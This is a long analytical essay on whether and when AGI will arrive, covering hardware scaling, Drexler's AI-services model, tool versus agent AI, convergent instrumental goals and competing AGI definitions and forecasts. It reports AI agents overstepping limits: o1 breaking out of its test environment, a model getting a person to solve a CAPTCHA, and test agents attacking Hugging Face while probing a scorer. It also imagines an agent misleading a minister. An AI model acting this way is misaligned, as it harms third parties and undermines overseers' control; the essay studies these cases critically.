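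However, the index does not measure how much computation each gain required. Dettmers's second premise predicts a steady rise if companies keep multiplying their computation. The 2026 scores are evidence against a plateau that had already begun, but not against one that begins when companies can no longer afford to multiply their computation again. Computation has also become harder to track directly, because the leading companies seldom publish how much they use in training.

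Construction plans suggest that companies will have much more computing hardware in 2027. SemiAnalysis (2026), a firm that researches chips and data centres, expects the industry to add 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that year and says that 60 gigawatts are under construction. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that SpaceX alone aims to add 6 to 8 gigawatts or more, at about $50 billion a gigawatt. SemiAnalysis disputed news reports that half of the data centres due in the United States in 2026 were cancelled, saying that its forecast for the sites the largest companies build themselves had moved by only about 1 per cent in six months.

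These are mostly forecasts and plans, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of power will end scaling by late 2027. They also show why Dettmers worries about cost. At $50 billion a gigawatt, 50 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion. The actual cost should be lower because some of that capacity will not power AI chips, but even a much smaller sum could not grow several-fold every year for long. SemiAnalysis is less confident about 2028 than about 2027, mainly because a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas could delay construction.

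Chips and memory may run short sooner than power. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026, and SemiAnalysis thinks the main shortage could move from data centres to chips. Manufacturers can build more chip factories. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that these cost little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware, so Nvidia could afford to subsidise them. But factories take years to build, so a shortage in 2027 could slow progress without being a permanent physical limit.

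Dettmers would be right about the date, and most of his critics wrong, if the best score on Epoch's index rose by fewer than five points during 2027 even though companies had trained models on much larger clusters. His case would also be stronger if Rubin and its successor did little more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than the B200, and if engineers stopped finding substantial savings in how chips work together. A slowdown would not confirm his forecast about physical limits if companies chose it for safety reasons or a permit freeze caused it. The forecast would have failed if the index gained another 14 points or so while chips kept getting cheaper for the same arithmetic.

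## Would engineers build one general mind or many specialised services?

Even if hardware leaves room for much more capable AI, companies may have no good reason to put every ability into one machine with aims of its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this case at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He accepts that AI could surpass people at every task, but he expects a large collection of systems to achieve this together and thinks a single general agent would add little value. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services.

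### How services could add up to general ability

An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for a bounded task with bounded resources. Drexler often uses the example of translation, in which the system receives text, produces a version in another language, and then stops. Some knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology improves translations, so a very good translation system might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has and still only translate.

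His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems come from research and development. People pick a problem, decide what kinds of solution to search and what counts as success, and run a training program.
2. The result is a system for that problem. Further work makes it faster, cheaper and more accurate at its own task, and seldom adds abilities that the task doesn't need.
3. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as writing code, choosing training settings and testing products. Services can take these over one at a time.
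4. Eventually there are services that can develop a new service for almost any task someone describes.
5. The whole collection can then do whatever people can do, although no single system in it can. General ability has arrived without a general agent.

Drexler (2018) said in his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, AI helps to improve AI, but no system has to rewrite itself. How fast AI would improve this way is a separate question.

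In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander compares building specialised AI services to what engineers did with physical strength. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Similarly, engineers don't have to combine writing, inventing and planning with goals and drives in one system, as evolution had to in the brain.

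Drexler also thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn could still solve them. AI developers already separate the two, since a training program does the learning and customers use the finished product. If the product does not change after release, its makers can test it thoroughly beforehand. They can still collect experience from every copy for the next version, as a maker of self-driving cars might do with millions of miles of driving a day.

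### A vaccine programme, done both ways

Suppose a health ministry wants to protect people against a new strain of flu before winter. The table shows how it might do this with either separate services or one agent.

| Stage | Separate services | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A service estimates how widely the strain will spread, then stops | The agent makes an estimate and keeps updating it |
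| Design | A service proposes several vaccines, with their likely benefits and side effects | The agent picks one and orders laboratory tests |
| Trials | A service works out how many volunteers the trial needs, and doctors run it | The agent hires a contractor and alters the trial as results arrive |
| Delivery | A service offers several plans, and the minister chooses one | The agent books factories and lorries according to its own plan |
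| Monitoring | A service reports unusual side effects to doctors | The agent decides whether vaccination should continue |

With services, the ministry's staff pass the results from each stage to the next. If they need leaflets in a language that no existing service handles well, they ask a development service to build a new service that can. Drexler thinks systems working on high-level plans should offer options with different trade-offs, so nobody has to rely on a system's prediction of what people want. One delivery plan might prevent the most deaths by supplying care homes first, while another might reach remote villages sooner. The minister can choose between them without a general theory of human welfare, and Drexler argues that automating biomedical research doesn't require one either.

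The agent would start from a single instruction, such as "keep deaths from flu as low as possible this winter". Its main advantage is being able to use what it learns at one stage in all the others. A slightly less effective vaccine that keeps in an ordinary fridge might save more lives than one that needs a deep freeze, because more clinics could stock it. A design service would miss this unless somebody thought to tell it how clinics store vaccines.

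However, measuring the agent's success across the whole programme also makes it risky. If the minister is thinking of cancelling the programme, a misleading report about the likely death toll might change the minister's mind and so reduce deaths, and a thorough search for effective plans could find that option. The delivery service's task does not reward such a report, because its work ends once it has produced some delivery plans.

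### The case for one broadly trained model

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that separate services would stay ahead of a single general agent. He thought deep learning had shown that a network that learns a whole job eventually works better than a system that engineers have divided into parts. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. He expected services to come first because they need less computation, but thought one integrated agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it.

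Drexler replied by email that a unified agent only seems simpler because its machinery is hidden, and that it would still need the machinery for every task. He had asked in his talk what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis, and why anybody would think of these as one task.

Language models have since provided an answer to the first two. Predicting the next token is a single task with a single measure of success, but a network that does it well on enough text has to learn some chemistry and Greek. It also learns a lot about how arguments work and what people usually mean, which helps with thousands of other tasks.

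Training a separate system for each task would therefore be very wasteful. Suppose, for illustration, that teaching a network language and general knowledge costs $1 billion, and adapting it to a particular job costs another $1 million. Building 1,000 services from scratch would cost about $1 trillion, while training one general model and adapting it 1,000 times would cost $2 billion. The general model is much cheaper whenever most of the learning is common to all the tasks.

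One commenter on Shah's summary came closer to what happened, suggesting that a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers could all use one shared language service, which would improve as they sent back information about their errors. Companies now train a general model first and then adapt it with further training or written instructions. Specialised models are still useful because a large general model is expensive to run. A company that translates millions of pages a day may save money by training a small model to imitate the large one on that task alone.

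Alexander wrote in 2019 that there was no reason to build one AI that both translated languages and played Go. He also described a future in which asking a campaign-running service to design a rocket would be like asking Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Today's language models will attempt any of these jobs. But he doubted that Drexler's model could handle tasks with very few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, and that doubt now looks well founded. People handle such tasks with common sense picked up in many other areas of life, and so far the best way to give a machine something similar has been to train it on nearly everything.

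### Tools and agents

Even a single general model need not act on its own. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AGI might work as a tool, like Google Maps. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool shows the user its results while the agent carries out the action. Misleading a driver would serve no goal of Google Maps, and the driver can ignore the route.

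Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons why agents would win anyway. One is economic. Customers do not really want good advice about the route, because what they want is to be at their destination without having driven there. A person who approves every step also slows everything down. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time, removing it makes the whole process faster by a factor of

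1 / (1 − p).

In high-speed share trading, for example, a firm whose human checks take up half the time of each decision could decide twice as fast without them. Such checks take up a larger share of the total time as the machines get faster. Suppose the ministry's programme involves 30 weeks of analysis and planning and 3 weeks of official review. Removing the review would save only 9 per cent of the time. If AI cut the analysis and planning to 3 weeks, removing the review would halve the total.

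A human check may also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which each player worked with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose between moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, more and more victories came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The economic argument is strong where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for vaccine development, because volunteers' immune systems take weeks to respond however fast the software is, and a bad decision could kill people. Drexler expects companies and armies to let AI make tactical decisions that need quick reactions. He expects them to keep strategic decisions in human hands, because people have time to compare the options and those in charge don't want to give up power. Gwern accepts that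 regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

His other reason is that the ability to act makes a system better at thinking. A medical trial that researchers adjust as results come in can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Similarly, an AI system can learn more from less data if it chooses which examples to study, how long to spend on a problem and when to look something up. Gwern adds a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever the tool does.

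This proof assumes the agent has learned when acting would be a mistake. It also compares only what the two can do, whereas a buyer has to consider what might go wrong. A hospital could reasonably prefer a slightly less capable system that cannot order drugs. But the broader point about thinking seems right, since programming agents do much better than a model that has to write a whole program without testing it.

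*Tools want to become agents* argues that the distinction between tools and agents may not last even if everyone starts with tools. In its example, an owner asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources the owner has. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge. The owner could refuse, but would then knowingly be accepting a worse plan.

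Somebody could also build an agent out of services. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Shah why a person couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and give both access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not count this as an AGI agent, because its aim would depend on what people asked for and they could read the plan before anyone used it. Dai worried that someone in a hurry would skip reading the plan. He also doubted Drexler's hope that people would have time to build strong defences with AI services before dangerous agents appeared, since anyone with the services could assemble an agent almost at once.

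Dai's design is much like the agents that companies now sell. The software that connects a language model to its tools is fairly simple, and most of the difficulty was in training a model good enough to make the arrangement useful. In 2023 Drexler himself wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge quite easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. He still saw no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be worth more than a well-organised group of agents with limited jobs.

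### How the model compares with the systems of 2026

Google gave a good example of current practice in May 2026, when it announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and reported that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had given the agents specialised roles, including one whose job was to detect and prevent cheating by the rest. The company released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system. Kapoor and Narayanan still consider the project further evidence that teams of agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

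From the outside this resembles Drexler's model. A few dozen agents divided the work, each with a limited job, and people decided what to build. He was also right that companies would run huge numbers of separate systems, that learning would mostly happen before release, and that AI would speed up AI development without any system rewriting itself. The popular picture of one machine that does everything fits these systems badly.

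In 2019 Drexler wrongly imagined that specialised services would run on specialised systems. Developers now usually get specialised behaviour by giving different instructions to copies of a general model. Drexler acknowledged this in 2023 and conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, though he did not think they had refuted it. A model that can fill any of the roles is also much closer to the popular idea of one general machine than he expected, even if nobody runs it as a single agent.

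His claim that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" is harder to grade. He always expected agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, to be useful products. He saw no point in agents that would keep transforming themselves in pursuit of open-ended goals, and companies do not sell those. But the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that the limits on the agents they do sell have loosened quickly. An agent that ran a business for a year on a fixed budget would still count as a service under Drexler's definition, because its time and resources would be bounded. It would also have far more room for long-term planning than a translation system, so the definition would offer little reassurance.

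### Where would a machine's aims come from?

LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued that intelligence is separate from the desire for power. On this view, people compete for power because our ancestors evolved that way, and a machine would have no such desire unless somebody gave it one. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument that aims come from the needs of living things leads to a similar conclusion. In a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, the Internet Governance Project states that "humans, not AI, are the ones who decide what tasks AI performs".

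Drexler supports part of this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a system does not become ambitious merely by becoming more intelligent. But the thesis also implies that a very intelligent system could have a goal that is dangerous to people. Whether it does depends on how its developers train it and what they ask it to do.

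Training for long tasks may produce something like determination, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the system did in its successful attempts. When a task takes hundreds of steps, many attempts will run into a problem, such as a missing file or a broken link. In most of the attempts that succeed, the system will have looked for another route and carried on. Over thousands of different tasks, this rewards a general tendency to get around obstacles, although nobody programmed it in.

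*Aren't AIs just tools?* makes this argument on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns of extinction from superhuman AI. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. In both cases people had supplied the goal, and the models pursued it in unexpected ways. The examples are good evidence of persistence but weak evidence that the models had developed goals of their own.

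Persistence matters more if the same means serve most goals. Bostrom argues that systems with a wide range of final goals would have reason to preserve themselves, improve their abilities and acquire resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. He calls these convergent instrumental goals. A machine might therefore seek power even though nobody gave it that goal.

Drexler replies that this depends on how far the goal extends. Suppose an agent labels 100 photographs an hour. It could instead spend its first 10 hours getting access to a second computer, and then label 200 an hour. After T hours it will have labelled

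- 100 × T photographs if it starts work at once, or
- 200 × (T − 10) if it gets the second computer first.

The second computer is worth the trouble only if T is more than 20. Looking for it would waste time if the deadline were 8 hours away, but having it would nearly double the output over a year. The size of the job matters too, since an agent with only 1,000 photographs to label could finish them in the 10 hours it would take to get the second computer.

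The calculation supports Drexler's view for short tasks and his critics' view for long ones. Developers can discourage an agent from using extra resources by lowering its score when it does, or they can block access to them. But they must identify the relevant resources in advance, and a capable agent may find some they overlooked.

The claim that *most* goals reward gaining power depends on how goals are chosen. Suppose an agent can either shut down now or stay on and bring about any one of nine other outcomes. If its goal were equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, staying on would be the better choice for nine goals out of ten. But developers do not pick goals at random. They can train a system to finish a job and stop, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. This counting argument is therefore more worrying as an account of training that goes wrong in unintended ways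 than as a forecast about every system.

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI carried out an unauthorised attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. This reading is provisional because the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI. If it is right, the agents were trying to understand the scorer as a way to do well on a test people had given them, rather than pursuing freedom or survival for its own sake.

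The Internet Governance Project is therefore right that people set the tasks, but they did not control how the agents carried them out. The incident is what one would expect if convergent instrumental goals arise from ordinary assignments. It does not show that the agents had aims that would outlast the test, like those of the machine in the popular picture. This difference matters to the argument about aims, but it does not make the incident much less serious for Hugging Face.

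### Adoption and human control

What companies build also depends on what their customers can use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish AI methods, the applications that developers build with them, and adoption by people and organisations. The three advance at different speeds, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades.

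Before a hospital can use a new model that reads scans well, for example, a company has to turn it into a product that works with patients' records, and regulators have to approve it. The hospital also has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A product that only reads scans can get through these steps more easily than an agent meant to run the whole hospital, because people can test it on past scans and see what it gets wrong. Slow adoption therefore probably favours systems with limited jobs, much as Drexler expected.

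Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. A system that is brilliant at planning investments but has no access to anyone's bank account would have a lot of capability and very little power. They predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

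The economic evidence has so far supported their view. In May 2026 they noted that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's risks, accepted their account of how slowly AI affects jobs. US growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing about what happens before organisations adopt AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a gradual effect on society does not make AI a normal tool that people can control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. An AI company testing its own agents does not have to wait either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so they could do damage before any hospital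 or bank adopted them.

Keeping people formally in charge may not be enough either. Gwern gives the example of drivers who follow satellite navigation until they can no longer find their own way or tell when it is wrong. An official who approves 500 of an agent's decisions a day is in much the same position. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on any single safeguard. They prefer this to restricting which models companies can release, since rivals can often match a leading model within months. But they say governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience.

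## Is there a single human level for machines to reach?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of Wired, denies the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with ants near the bottom, people some way up, and machines climbing past them. If that picture were right, machines would have to draw level with people at some point. Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is hopeless at most things people find easy.

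1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, each with its own scale.
2. Machines improve at these abilities at very different speeds.
3. A machine will therefore be far above people at some abilities before it matches them at others.
4. So there will be no moment at which machines and people are equal.

The history of AI supports the view that there is no single human level, since machines have passed people at different tasks over a span of about 80 years. Electronic computers passed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. No model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need until 2026.

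A machine could still someday pass people at the last ability where they lead. It could then do everything people can, but it would hardly be at a human level, because it would have been far better than people at most things for years. Kelly's argument therefore refutes the claim that there is a definite human level, but it does not show that no machine will be general.

He also makes two stronger claims. The first, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, goes too far. If one pupil gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can say she did better without deciding how to weigh French against algebra. The second is that no single machine will ever do everything better than we do, because engineers always face trade-offs and a tool for every job does none very well. But trade-offs apply to a fixed budget. A modern phone takes better pictures than most cameras of the 1990s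 and also calculates faster than any pocket calculator of that time.

Abilities also tend to improve together in AI systems. Two studies from 2024 found that many abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but larger models have usually improved on most of them at once.

### Sudden arrivals that come from the scoring

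Even a single ability may seem to arrive suddenly when it has improved gradually. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), give the example of arithmetic with five-digit numbers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answers correct |
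|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

If an addition test gave no credit for partly correct answers, models would seem to go from being unable to add to being able to add within one or two versions, even though counting correct digits would show steady progress. Some announcements that a machine has reached human level at something may also result from how the test was scored.

### A score out of 100

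Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, accept that intelligence has many parts and try to measure each one. They count a system as an AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of these abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together.

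The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points and divided into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting when the rules of a task change without warning. The points are added up, and a system with 100 is an AGI. Physical skills don't count.

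| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing memories, which people need for ordinary tasks such as recalling yesterday's shopping list or applying a colleague's correction from last week. Hendrycks and colleagues think users overlook this gap because developers work around it, for instance by putting a company's entire code in the model's input every time. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people may mistake them for real breadth.

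Two systems with the same total score can differ greatly in what they can do. Suppose system A scores 8 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 10 on eight of them and 0 on storing memories and visual processing. Both total 80 points. A is slightly weak at everything but could probably learn an office job. B would draft a perfect contract, but it could not read the chart attached to it and would forget every correction by the next morning.

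A plain total lets strengths make up for any weakness. One alternative is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root. A still gets 8 out of 10, but B gets 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. However, the geometric mean makes the first small gain in a missing ability look enormous. If B gained just 1 point in each of its two missing abilities, its plain total would rise from 80 to 82, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 6.3 out of 10.

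In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn 9 points for its speed, although it could not retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They say a system that scored 90 points but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

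The disputed weights affect only how close to AGI a system appears to be, because a system needs full marks for every ability to reach 100, however the points are divided. The definition therefore does allow a definite date of arrival. But the score for each ability is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that proves new theorems gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that can only do calculus. A system that reached 100 could still have extremely uneven abilities.

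### Profiles in 2026

Newer models have filled some of the gaps in that table, but their abilities are still uneven. Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on unsolved mathematical problems yet scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which most people can work out fairly quickly. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions.

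According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Astra's overall score on the firm's index was no higher than its predecessor's. It scored 98 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can complete business tasks that involve several programs.

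Those last two percentages are not directly comparable, because designers can make a benchmark as hard as they like. Most office workers would score close to zero on FrontierMath, and they might not get full marks on AutomationBench. The losses to an older model are better evidence that abilities still vary separately, since both models took the same tests.

Results for a single ability can also depend on the test used. Hendrycks and colleagues give up to 4 points for not making things up, and GPT-5 scored zero. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra's rate of such errors was 4.2 per cent, down from 12.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92 to 51 per cent. Both found a large improvement, but they give very different impressions of how much more is needed.

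### Are people general?

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed Yann LeCun's view that even human intelligence is not general. Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He described brains as "extremely general" and argued that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

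Two months later, LeCun gave a longer answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors argue that people are good at what mattered to their ancestors' survival and feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with an ordinary chess program, and we admire him because he is much better than other people. They add that a brain with limited time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

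People can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for sorting pictures into two groups, even when the pictures are very small. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid in black and white. A rule has to assign each of these pictures to one group or the other, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes about 10³⁰ bits. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and if each stored ten bits, it could hold about 10¹⁵ bits.

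This is true, but nearly all of those rules are patternless, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, and nobody would want to learn them. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A person with unlimited time and paper can follow any program, but so can an old laptop with unlimited storage, and nobody calls that an AGI. Both men seem to be describing the same human abilities, one by comparing them with everything conceivable and the other by ignoring their limits. The relevant measure for AGI is the range of tasks people actually learn, which is remarkably wide. People invented chess, for example, though evolution did not prepare them for it.

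Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks, each task gets less. Training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at all of them. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well.

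The one exception they allow is that a broad system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Some large language models already work a little like this, using only a few of their parts for each token. A general model can also use a program like AlphaFold as a tool. In both cases, the specialisation is hidden from the user, who sees what looks like one general machine.

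The paper proposes replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. It objects to the word "general", to copying people, and to relying on one kind of network. It doesn't deny that very capable machines will arrive, since Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI.

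They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI partly because checking whether a system meets it would mean testing the system on an endless list of tasks. They would measure progress toward their own goal by how fast a system learns new skills, but someone would still have to choose the skills, and they leave open how to decide which ones are useful.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they have the same aim. Another is presuming value-neutrality, or treating the choice of goal as purely technical when it also depends on what people value. Instead of another single goal, they recommend pursuing many specific ones and giving more disciplines and communities a say. A hospital that asked for fewer missed tumours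 could tell whether it had got what it wanted, which it couldn't do if it asked for AGI. This is good advice on choosing goals, but it isn't evidence about whether a general machine will exist.

### Has it already happened?

If there is no clear human level, some people will think that machines have already passed it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this claim in 2023, arguing that language models were already general in the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they accept, the languages they use, and their ability to follow instructions for tasks they weren't trained on. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable. On this view, AGI can make simple mistakes, because a system can be general without performing well.

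Their claim covers information tasks that people can state in words and score. Models in 2023 could attempt almost any of these, but "competently" overstated how well they did many of them, particularly long ones. Gary Marcus replied the same month in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made the case again in Nature, with much better models as evidence. As Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains, they describe three tiers of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think leading models have reached the first two, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans. They also say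 a general intelligence need not have goals of its own, so what they call AGI differs from the popular picture.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". They say that children have general intelligence, but a machine with a ten-year-old's abilities would not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most paid work. Someone can therefore accept everything they say about general intelligence and still think that AGI in OpenAI's sense is years away.

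Even people who believe AGI has arrived may not think it arrived at a particular moment. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in January that AGI was here but that we will never know exactly when it came.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might say AGI was created at about that time, and perhaps with that model. The company's launch materials made no such claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

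The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra an AGI on the same day, although the model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in the foundation's games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so they test only a small part of that ability. The foundation had also said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its position predates Astra's result.

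Marcus agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He also signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, under which no system counts as an AGI until it can store new memories as an educated adult does.

Money can depend on these judgements. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a declaration that an independent panel of experts would have to verify. The panel would have to choose a definition of AGI before it could say yes or no on a particular date.

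### How the definition moves the date

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most intellectual tasks, an "expert" one beats 90 per cent of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" beats 99 per cent. All three levels are defined by human performance, and a machine might reach them many years apart.

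This matters for forecasts. The website Metaculus asks the public when certain events will happen and combines the answers. In late July 2026, its forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. Its training data must also include fewer than ten copies of that exam, so a model trained on much of the web may not qualify, however good it is at mathematics.

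Metaculus's forecast for the first "general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a much harder Turing test, get strong results in many academic subjects and in programming, and assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands. The two questions each had 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters, so their different definitions presumably explain much of the four-year difference between the forecasts.

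The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events.

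| What counts as AGI | Date |
|---|---|
| Competence at nearly any information task that people can put into words (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | 2023 or earlier |
| What people may later call AGI (Brockman) | about September 2026 |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus's first "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (superforecasters) | 2047, if before 2100 |
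| The same (experts) | 2050, if before 2100 |

The condition in the last two rows makes the dates earlier than they would be without it. An 80 per cent chance of arrival this century, and an even chance that any such arrival comes by 2050, give only about a 40 per cent chance of arrival by 2050. The date by which these experts would give arrival an even chance is therefore after 2050.

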